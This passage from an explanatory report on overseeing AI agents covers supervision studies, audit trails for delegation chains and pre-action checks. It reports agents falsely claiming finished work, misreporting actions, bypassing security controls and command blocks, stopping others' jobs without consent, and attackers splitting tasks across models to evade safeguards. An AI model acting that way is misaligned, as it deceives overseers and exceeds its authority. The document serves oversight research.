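Because a review of finished work comes too late for a payment, some products let users follow the agent as it acts.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than whether people corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in successful interventions.

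Planning still helps even if people correct the same share of problematic actions as before. If it halves the number of those actions, half as many will go uncorrected. This also suggests that a person's judgement is more useful before the run. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether a risky moment was recognisable as one that called for judgement.

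*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined agents on websites whose designs manipulate visitors' choices. People who supervised the agents improved the results, mainly by stopping a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to follow both the agent's written plan and a live view of its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as the screen changed. Trying to interpret the agent's actions also left participants less able to notice manipulation on the page. They were frustrated that the agent asked them to confirm an order but picked from several valid options without consulting them.

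### The shortcuts developers use

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers did most of their oversight before or after a run. Beforehand, they set limits, wrote standing instructions, planned the work with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent live, perhaps because the small jobs finished quickly.

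Some developers reviewed agents' code very thoroughly. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes. Agents' code was also harder to review than the developers' own. One developer spent a long time trying to make a small change, such as adjusting a font size, in code that the agent had written. If a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change several other things too, so the developer had to start the whole review again.

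To cope, the developers used shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, although agents sometimes depart from their plans. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but this check would have missed every silent defect in the Python experiment. They skimmed code, summaries and reasoning for anything odd, which may reveal a missing file but probably not a plausible guess at a price. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and felt safer if they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

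Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Passi, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which describes the shortcuts as practical but predicts that they will lead to worse control as agents become more capable. The interviews can't settle this, because they don't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were heavy users of agents. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, only 30.8% of respondents said that they review an agent's changes step by step, and they may still miss errors.

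### Failures that users expect to miss

Experiments with planted errors cover only the mistakes that researchers think of. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looks for a wider range in 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It focuses on failures in how an agent carried out its task, not cases where the task was too hard for it. A language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types, a classification they call MANDATE.

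The most frequent failure, at 15.4% of the 6,623 in those posts, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the failures, departed from the expected course of action in 11.5%, and misreported their own actions in 10.3%. These percentages don't show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of these communities were about coding tools or running models at home. The language model also missed some failures because the team had set it to avoid false alarms.

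The researchers then asked 73 experienced users of agents to read short scenarios, each illustrating one type of failure, and to rate how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious types as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed. The failures they considered both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and misreporting an action. They rated needless requests for permission as one of the least serious.

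If these ratings are right, users will mostly notice the failures that matter least. But participants rated written scenarios and didn't have to notice any failures themselves. Each type of failure had only 14 to 17 raters, and the correlation is between averages for the 23 types. The two ratings also may not be independent, since a participant could rate a failure as serious because she imagines it going unnoticed for weeks.

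Self-reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Five of 17 raters said an agent of theirs had bypassed a security control, and one of 14 said an agent had exposed private information, but the true numbers could be higher. Memory is also unreliable. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure before showing them any scenarios, only about half described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 81% of those who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it.

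### When checking is worth the time

A good reply to much of this evidence is that skilled users do step in, as the rising interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users suggests, and that checking everything would waste most of their time. One participant in the Reddit researchers' survey found that an agent's changes went beyond the request, discarded them all and redid the fix by hand. This person now reviews every set of changes without relying on the agent's summary, but considered the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again. Dissanayake and colleagues also say that users shouldn't need to be constantly vigilant, because reviewing everything would remove the point of delegating.

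A rough calculation supports them. Suppose each check takes *c* minutes, a share *p* of outputs contain an error, and checks catch a share *h* of those errors. The average time spent for each error caught is

*c* / (*p* × *h*).

If each check takes five minutes and catches 40% of errors, a user whose agent is wrong 2% of the time spends 625 minutes, more than ten hours, for each error she catches. If the error would take an hour to fix later, she should skip the checks. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, each caught error takes about an hour of checking, roughly as long as fixing it later, so the decision is much closer. People who check less as their agents improve may therefore be behaving sensibly, even if they miss more of the errors that remain.

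The reply depends on people saving their attention for the actions where an error would do serious harm, and it isn't clear that they do. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants managed a website's content across 16 scenarios and could either do each task themselves or give it to an agent. They didn't systematically keep the riskier operations for themselves. Differences between people accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the agent, and the kind of operation had no significant effect. The study measured delegation, not checking, but people who don't sort tasks by risk before delegating them may not do so when they review the agent's work.

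The employee would lose very little by ignoring her agent's searches. If she had five minutes to check the agent's work, it would be best to look at the other fares just before it paid for the ticket.

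## Whether work shared among agents and systems can be traced

Checking the other fares before payment is simple if one agent both finds and buys the ticket. But an agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents or outside services, or have to deal with agents that act for other people. Smyth and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave work to sub-agents in 61 of 100 reviewing runs where nobody had told it to, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Each hand-off creates another record, often in another place, and anyone who wants to know what happened has to piece them together.

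### One hand-off, step by step

Suppose the employee tells her agent that a meeting might move, so her ticket must be changeable if the budget allows. The agent passes the flight to a sub-agent run by a booking service, with a note: "Return flight, these dates, up to $650. Traveller would like flexibility." The sub-agent finds the $620 non-refundable ticket and the $710 flexible one, buys the cheaper ticket, and replies that it has booked a flight for $620.

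| Stage | What changes | Who has a record | What that record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent writes the note | A requirement becomes a preference, and a $650 limit appears | The main agent's company and the booking service | Any reason for the limit |
| The sub-agent searches | It sees both fares | The booking service | The $1,500 budget and the employee's own words |
| The sub-agent pays | It uses card details that the main agent supplied | The booking service, the airline and the card company | The terms on which she agreed to a purchase |
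| The sub-agent replies | It leaves out the flexible fare | The main agent's company and the booking service | Any sign that there was a choice |

Details can be lost as soon as a main agent writes instructions for a sub-agent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, includes a system whose coding sub-agent starts every job as a new conversation. The sub-agent knows only what the main agent writes to it and what it can read in a shared workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because *AppSci-Bench* attributed the failure to the sub-agent if the detail arrived after the code was written. On a compliance-review task, builds with this kind of loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

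An instruction can also lose force when one agent passes it to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that should block an action until somebody meets them in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. They confirmed that the first agent had spotted the problem, kept all permissions the same, and varied only what the next agent received. When the next agent received the requirement's state directly, the block always remained in place. Summaries and plans repeatedly turned the requirement into a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and set aside. Compaction can have a similar effect within one agent, but after a hand-off the main agent may still have the original instruction intact, so an investigator who checks only that agent's memory could miss the change.

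When one model delegates a task to another, the reason for a failure can be lost. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search system in which one model plans and another retrieves. The planning model requested growth figures from the World Bank's website, but the retrieving model couldn't open a page because the site blocked bots. Unless the retrieving model passes on that reason, the planning model can't distinguish a blocked page from a figure that doesn't exist.

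The payment looks normal to the airline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes requests that come from known software with a valid credential and pass every formal check, but can't be traced to a person. It considers these more dangerous than requests without a credential, because they appear legitimate. It also cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, and concludes that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That overstates the result, since an organisation that could trace actions everywhere except in one old system would also fall outside the 28%.

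Even if everyone keeps a log, someone has to match the entries. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary monitoring can record every action correctly and still not show which actions belonged to the same delegation. If the booking service buys hundreds of tickets a minute, the time of purchase won't show which one came from the employee's request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping the records coherent to the operator of the software that distributes the work. For the trip, that operator is the company behind the main agent, which may have no right to read the booking service's log.

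The employee sees even less. Her agent's report probably reads "I booked your flight", which does not mention that another company's agent chose it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns that such a summary does not show whether an agent made a decision itself or delegated it.

### A decision made in pieces

It is hard to say who decided that the employee's ticket would be non-refundable. The main agent set a $650 limit before seeing any fares. The sub-agent kept to that limit without any information about the trip's $1,500 total budget or the employee's requirement for flexibility. Neither agent compared the flexible ticket with the total budget, so neither log contains that comparison.

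An audit log is normally designed for decisions made at one point, where a system takes in information, applies some logic and produces a result. When agents delegate to one another, the decision is spread over a branching set of smaller ones. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this *decision diffusion* and describes two related problems. Each agent keeps its own records, often with no shared label to connect them. Responsibility is also unclear, because the main agent has authority but cannot see the sub-agent's reasoning, and the sub-agent has control but does not know the wider purpose. The reason an agent was allowed to make a purchase may exist only in a prompt that the harness later discards.

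Solozobov compares kinds of automated system on six types of evidence that an investigator would want, such as the information behind a decision and the thresholds it had to pass. Without additional logging, systems that follow fixed rules produce five of the six, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, machine learning with a human reviewer produces one, and teams of agents produce none.

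That zero is less discouraging than it looks, because the scale gives no credit for evidence that needs extra logging. Solozobov expects that linked records of each delegation would make four of the six types at least partly available. The ratings are his judgements alone, and he didn't test the proposal on a working system. He also acknowledges that the linked records would stop at any outside company that refuses to reveal what its agent did, as the booking service might.

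Explaining each agent's behaviour and adding the explanations together fails for several reasons, according to Zhu and colleagues. For example, an error at step *t* may restrict an agent's reasoning at *t* + 2, affect its choice of tool at *t* + 4 and cause a visible failure only at *t* + 7. An explanation of the last step would show that the action made sense given what the agent knew by then, as the purchase on the trip did given the $650 limit.

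They also examine SHAP, a popular method that scores the contribution of each of *n* inputs by comparing all 2^*n* combinations in which each is either present or absent. This works if the model can still produce something useful with an input missing. But suppose one agent searches for flights, another chooses one and a third pays. Of the eight combinations, only the one with all three agents produces a ticket. SHAP would therefore give each agent one-third of the credit for the booking, even if only one of them had made a mistake. According to Zhu and colleagues, no established method explains the messages between agents either, so an investigator can't readily tell which message an agent misunderstood.

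### Losses along a chain

Small gaps in the records matter more as a chain of hand-offs gets longer. As an illustration, suppose a task passes through ten hand-offs, and each one independently keeps a usable record 95% of the time. The chance that all ten records survive is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so an investigator could trace the whole chain only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each hand-off would need to keep a usable record about 99.5% of the time.

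This result assumes that records are lost independently. If one harness keeps all ten records and loses either all of them or none, the whole chain is traceable 95% of the time. If no two records are ever lost together, the figure falls to 50%. On average, nine and a half of the ten records survive, and a missing one may not matter to a particular question. For example, the employee can find out about her ticket without the record of her hotel.

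The content of a message can deteriorate in the same way. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% each time. GPT-3.5 is very old, and the rewrites deliberately changed the style, so current agents may preserve instructions much better.

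If the logs are gone, an auditor may still be able to recover some information about authorship. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes that each agent mark its text with its own secret key as it writes, so that an auditor with a register of the keys can later identify which agent wrote each part. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), this method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent in teams of four to six. It requires every agent to cooperate in advance, and it would show which agent wrote "Flight booked" but not why that agent ignored the flexible fare.

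### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Even when every agent in a team completes its own task, the combined result can be harmful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

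Those goals conflict. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, so the average cost was at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents, a difference of about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. The pattern didn't hold in a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to weigh limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Mythos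 Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read every agent's transcript and note whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the complete sepsis program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than single agents to do each one. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs, but the difference fell to four points after accounting for the three behaviours. The researchers call the problem *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others are present.

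This is a statistical association. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its findings with quotations. The three behaviours also explained the gap less well for the recommender, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

The team also tried several remedies. The table shows how much each raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

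| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 13, but not statistically significant |
| A safety document, which the manager writes before dividing the work | 15 |
| A safety lead, one coder who is responsible for the whole program and may change any file | 26 |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | 32 |

Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Using the document and the lead together was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, while the lead alone had uneven results with two of the five models. The document barely changed how often anyone tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. All the models were Claude models, and teams of other models may behave differently.

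If a coder never runs the complete program, no log entry will show it. Srinivasan and colleagues could detect the missing tests because they had all nine transcripts and knew what to look for. Appointing a safety lead would probably help an investigator too, since one transcript should then contain the test.

### Agents that act for different people

The coders shared an employer, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users had different goals and drew on the same limited resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could communicate. The results below are for Claude Opus 5.

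| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget, among 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

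In the remaining setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

The delivery logs for those group orders would mislead an investigator by suggesting that the agent that placed the order had known about the request and ignored it. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, that agent had been sent the request beforehand. But the request had reached the text that the model was working from in only 47% to 67% of runs, because messages could wait unread while the agent finished its turn. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in that text, and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

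Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed team runs with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47% succeeded, almost no improvement over the unchanged reruns. A lead did help teams sharing the computing budget, where the problem seems to have been that nobody set priorities.

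Opus 5 teams often missed cases even when at least one agent had every fact about the patient's urgency. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, this was true of 80% of the missed cases. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had all the facts about urgency when it last acted. Clearer instructions, including one not to put off urgent patients by offering alternatives, raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's result.

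GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other researchers' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Those runs usually scored higher overall, but a researcher who looked only at her own agent's log might see that her job had stopped but not why. Even a complete record of agents' messages isn't dependable evidence, because it would include any unsupported claims they made. In the group orders, a Claude model judged that Opus 5 agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of runs, though nobody compared its judgements with a human's.

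### Harms that no single log shows

Hammond and colleagues warn that an AI system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm as part of a network. In one of their experiments, two models controlled cars on a two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind. The researchers had trained one model to move right, following American rules, and the other to move left, following Indian rules. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. An investigator would have to compare the two cars' logs to find the mistake, because each log alone would show a car following its rules correctly.

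People can exploit the same blind spot. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker split harmful jobs between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. Less than 3% of attempts with either model alone produced the vulnerable code the attacker wanted, but 43% of attempts with both models did. The company behind the capable model might see only a difficult, harmless-looking programming request.

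Tracing the actions that caused damage may not settle who has to pay for it. A court might find that neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected what it did, in which case neither might be liable. If several parties are liable, however, the law sometimes lets the victim recover the full loss from any one of them.

Hammond and colleagues aimed to classify risks, not measure how often they occur, and their experiments used models that are several generations old. They also note that systems of many agents could be more robust than single agents if designers use them well.

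### When dividing the work helps

Dividing a task can also make it easier to follow. A single agent arranging the whole trip might never have stated how much it was willing to spend on the flight. Because the main agent had to write a note to the sub-agent, the $650 limit is written down where an investigator can find it. A narrow role also gives the investigator a standard for judging an agent's behaviour. For example, a sub-agent that should only search for flights has no reason to open the employee's email.

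Smyth and colleagues found some indirect support for this. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left a review incomplete, they falsely claimed to have finished it in 56% of the runs that used sub-agents and 74% of those that didn't. But the agents chose when to delegate, and did so more on some jobs than others, so delegation may not have caused the difference.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that compared strategies for supervising agents) provides more direct evidence. Experts examined 220 failed runs from three systems and identified the component responsible for each failure and the step at which it became unavoidable. A model given only what each component had produced identified the right component in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. When it was also given what each component had received and how the system was set up, those figures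 rose to 66% and 30%. This improvement supports keeping the notes that agents write to one another as well as their results. The output-only results also count somewhat against Solozobov's prediction that nobody can assign responsibility without a shared system of tracing, although these outputs were at least all in one place.

Two of the three systems were teams of agents, and the other was a single coding agent with separate parts for jobs such as planning. With full records, the model found the right step in about 31% of failures for each team and 30% for the single agent. Dividing the work among agents seems to have made little difference to how often the model found the right step, but the coding agent's tasks were also different and may have been easier or harder to analyse.

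Newer models are better at identifying which agent caused a failure than at finding the exact mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on failures that averaged 29 steps. The model named the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%. The percentages imply only 28 transcripts, so neither figure is precise. Still, knowing the right agent is useful because a person can read that agent's transcript first.

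Clear roles also affect which agent is blamed for an error. When one agent made an error that a second agent was assigned to catch, the experts working with Chen and colleagues blamed the second agent for missing it, as long as the system could still have recovered. If no agent had been assigned to check, the error would count against the agent that made it.

In all of these tests, researchers had every agent's transcript. If the employee's company could read the booking service's log, it would find the $710 fare in the search results and the $650 limit in the note. It could then tell her within minutes why she can't change her flight.

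## What oversight of multi-step actions requires

But by then the employee would already have the wrong ticket. A good record can explain such a mistake, but preventing it would have required someone to forbid the purchase in advance or stop it at payment. Besides a record, overseeing an agent's actions therefore requires a written scope of authority, checks before actions that are hard to undo, a way to show users the choices they left open, a way to stop the agent and reverse its work, and a person with enough time and skill to use all of these.

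### A written scope of authority

The employee gave her agent some dates, a budget and a company card, but she never decided which purchases it could make without her. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that developers bury such decisions in prompts, tool descriptions and software settings. They propose recording these decisions in a policy that sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers. In one of their examples, a system prepares hospital patients for discharge. It may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order, even if someone tells it to.

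A policy for the conference trip might look like this.

| Tier | What the travel agent may do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Read the calendar, search for fares and hotels, and make reservations with free cancellation |
| Advisory (the employee must approve) | Buy a ticket, pay the registration fee, or cancel a reservation |
| Prohibited | Open her email, or spend more than $1,500 in total |

The policy also sets conditions under which the agent must stop. The hospital system has to hand back control if it can't resolve a gap in a patient's chart within two hours, and the travel agent could stop if no changeable ticket fitted the budget. Arora and colleagues think somebody should deliberately decide whether an agent keeps trying, because agents often run out of control when nobody has decided.

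Arora and colleagues say a team should first justify using an agent at all. Their six criteria include whether the steps are too unpredictable to fix in advance and whether the team can limit the harm. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of the six, so they recommend a simpler system that sends each change to a model and shows a developer the model's comments. That system has far fewer actions to oversee.

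Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a similar document for office work. (He is not the economist who analysed the repairman.) His "delegation contract" is an internal record, not a legal agreement, that states what evidence an agent needs before it acts. For example, an agent that answers billing questions may send a standard reply about an invoice only if the ledger entry matches, the company has approved the wording, and nothing in the case suggests fraud or hardship.

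Holmström also wants managers to renew the contract whenever the model, its instructions or the company's rules change. An agent that handles one step well may fail at the next, even if the two look alike, so he treats each increase in independence as a new decision that needs its own evidence. Otherwise, a manager might let an agent waive fees because it explains them well.

However, a document can't block a payment, and an agent can lose an instruction when its harness compacts the conversation. Holmström distinguishes authority (what the agent may do) from permission (the technical access that makes it possible). The two should match as closely as possible, as they would if the card itself had a $1,500 limit.

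The same applies when one agent passes work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. The booking service would then receive a payment credential for one ticket costing up to $710, not the employee's card details. The credential could enforce the price limit, but only the booking service or the airline could check that the ticket was changeable. For long chains, the paper suggests fixed points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

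None of these three papers tests its proposal. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and plan to try the policy on real systems. The closest evidence is that a written safety document improved the programs that teams of agents wrote for sepsis treatment, but it set out goals and cautions, not permissions. Written scopes also can't list everything, and Jack Luo, for example, didn't think to rule out a dating site. A sensible default would put any action missing from the policy into the advisory tier, although a short policy would then produce many prompts.

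### Records and identifiers

Even a log that the agent doesn't write can be incomplete. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when guidance reaches coding agents, treats structured logs and step-by-step tracking of file changes as techniques that developers already have. But it cites one paper on file changes that tracking may miss because the agent made them through general system commands, and another on an agent that could bypass a block on certain commands by using Python code. A log might therefore show that the agent ran a script without showing which files the script changed. To capture those changes, the harness needs to record the state of the files before and after each step, as well as the call itself. It should also keep the log somewhere the agent can't edit.

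When several companies are involved, somebody has to connect their logs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers. An identifier could be as simple as a line of text that the harness adds to a request to a website. It might show only that an AI agent sent the request, or it might point to a particular agent and a card with details such as its user, developer and permissions, and whether a person or another agent started it. A website could turn away agents whose cards didn't meet its security standards, and a regulator investigating a scam could ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

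Identifying the agent isn't quite enough in the employee's case, because the booking service's agent would use the same identifier for every ticket it bought. The main agent's company would also need to create a label unique to her trip, and the booking service and the airline would have to store that label with the purchase. An investigator could then search all three companies' logs for that label.

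A dishonest agent could copy another agent's identifier, so Chan and colleagues expect that unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of where they came from. Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to check work that the main agent's company can't see. The booking service would monitor its own agent, sign a report on its actions, and send the report up the delegation chain. The main agent's company would have to trust the booking service's checks, but it could later prove what the booking service had claimed.

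Developers have begun to turn such ideas into software. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, provides a technical mechanism for each of the nine parts of Tomašev and colleagues' framework, including monitoring and rollback. But a protocol helps only if the companies at both ends of a hand-off adopt it.

Better records also threaten privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that if an agent runs much of a person's life, information about the agent may amount to information about the person, which governments or companies could misuse. They suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, removing names where possible, and making investigators justify each request. Software can also check actions as they happen without storing them. That would catch a payment over a set limit, but it would leave nothing to examine if someone discovered a problem later. In 2024, Google's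 option for customers who didn't want their data logged still kept logs for 72 hours, but those logs would be gone if the employee took weeks to find out that her ticket was non-refundable.

### Checks before actions that are hard to undo

People who have to sign off on every step soon stop reading the approval prompts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a system to let routine work proceed and require human attention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Holmström would put checks just before actions such as sending a message or changing a record.

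This could remove nearly all the prompts in some kinds of work. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to study agents' reports, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands. These included deleting a folder with everything in it, and overwriting the shared history of a project's code. At that rate, a run of 200 actions contains on average

200 × 1,148 / 355,942 ≈ 0.65

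irreversible commands. A user who approved only these would get about two prompts in three runs, compared with 600 if she approved every action. Anthropic's estimate for its customers' agents, 0.8% of tool calls, would give 1.6 prompts per run.

The 0.3% is only a rough guide. A search for command patterns misses an irreversible email but counts the deletion of a folder of temporary files. The rate is also higher in other kinds of work. Two of the travel agent's ten actions were payments, and another cancelled a hotel room that someone else might then have taken.

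The harness also has to recognise an irreversible action before running it. Let *r* be the share of actions that are irreversible, *s* the share of those that the harness recognises, and *f* the share of other actions that it flags by mistake. A run of *N* actions then produces

*N* × [*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

prompts. With *N* = 200, *r* = 0.0032, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, that is about 4.6 prompts per run, four of which are false alarms. Reducing *f* to 0.002 would bring the total down to about one. So a user's workload may depend less on how many dangerous actions the agent takes than on how often the harness mistakes a safe action for a dangerous one. Meanwhile, one irreversible action in 20 would still go through without a check.

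Checking actions one at a time also misses irreversible harm that builds up from reversible steps. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and opening a web page usually doesn't either. But if an agent puts the file's contents in the web address it requests, it sends them to whoever runs the site. Arora and colleagues propose that the policy forbid some combinations of tools and require a check, by a person or by fixed software, before a later step that changes something.

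Other harms come from repetition. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for agents that spend above a certain amount, use a lot of computing power or start many sub-agents, and pausing them until the user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. A harness could do this by adding up what it would cost to undo everything since the last approval. If each booking has a $50 cancellation fee and the limit is $200, the harness would ask for approval before the fifth booking. The damage from 500 unwanted text messages is much harder to express in dollars than a cancellation fee.

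The timing of a check matters too, because a prompt for the $620 ticket would have come before the agent found the registration fee. The agent could have put a fare and a room on hold, if the airline and hotel allowed it, and read the conference page before paying for anything. One prompt at the end could then have covered all the payments.

### Showing users the choices they left open

That prompt would still have had limited use if it had shown only the trip the agent chose. Two experiments in autumn 2026 tested ways to show people what an agent had decided for them.

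*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a panel beside an agent's chat window. While the agent works, a second model reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its unfinished output, then lists decisions that the user's request didn't settle and ideas worth exploring. In the paper's example, a user asks for a website to organise a shared meal, and Sidecar points out the formula the agent chose for calculating how many dishes the guests need. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, but the user can turn a suggestion into her next instruction.

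Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. A typical wait for the agent lasted just over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
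| Felt involved in what the agent was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants discovered a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One of them, using Sidecar, saw what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. When the same person worked without Sidecar, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the interface it had built.

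The higher mental demand came partly from thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and partly from working out how the suggestions related to it. Participants found suggestions about steps too far ahead tiring. Some suggestions were also about the wrong things. A designer without a coding background saw questions about an algorithm she was happy to leave to the agent, but she would have liked to know where it had got its fonts and spacing.

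Pu and colleagues didn't test what participants knew about the agent's decisions, or whether the finished videos and tools were better. Five participants said novelty had affected how much they engaged. Many looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so they may have noticed more of the decisions Sidecar listed and fewer of those it missed.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed people the alternatives after the agent had finished its work. They describe a teacher who asks an agent to find the price of aquarium tickets for her class. She checks the price against the website and it is correct, but the agent has assumed that all the children live in the state. She could have corrected the assumption if she had known that residents pay less.

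In the experiment, 48 people with some knowledge of statistics looked at AI-run analyses of two questions. One was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and the other was whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For one question, each person saw a single analysis. For the other, they saw three or nine, which differed in defensible choices such as which variables to include. They gave their own estimate before and after. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards a result:

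weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (result shown − initial estimate).

Seeing several analyses reduced the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average. For example, someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. With the average reduction, this person would have ended at about 3.2. The standardised effect was −0.63, and the evidence for a reduction was strong. People also ended closer to the middle of the full set of results.

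They took 138 seconds longer to review several analyses than one, and found both the task and the display more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to reduce the weight a little further and to take about 26 seconds more, but both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no difference. Three alternatives may be enough for people to realise that there was a choice. Few seemed to realise this unaided, as only six of the 48 named a specific alternative when asked what they would try next.

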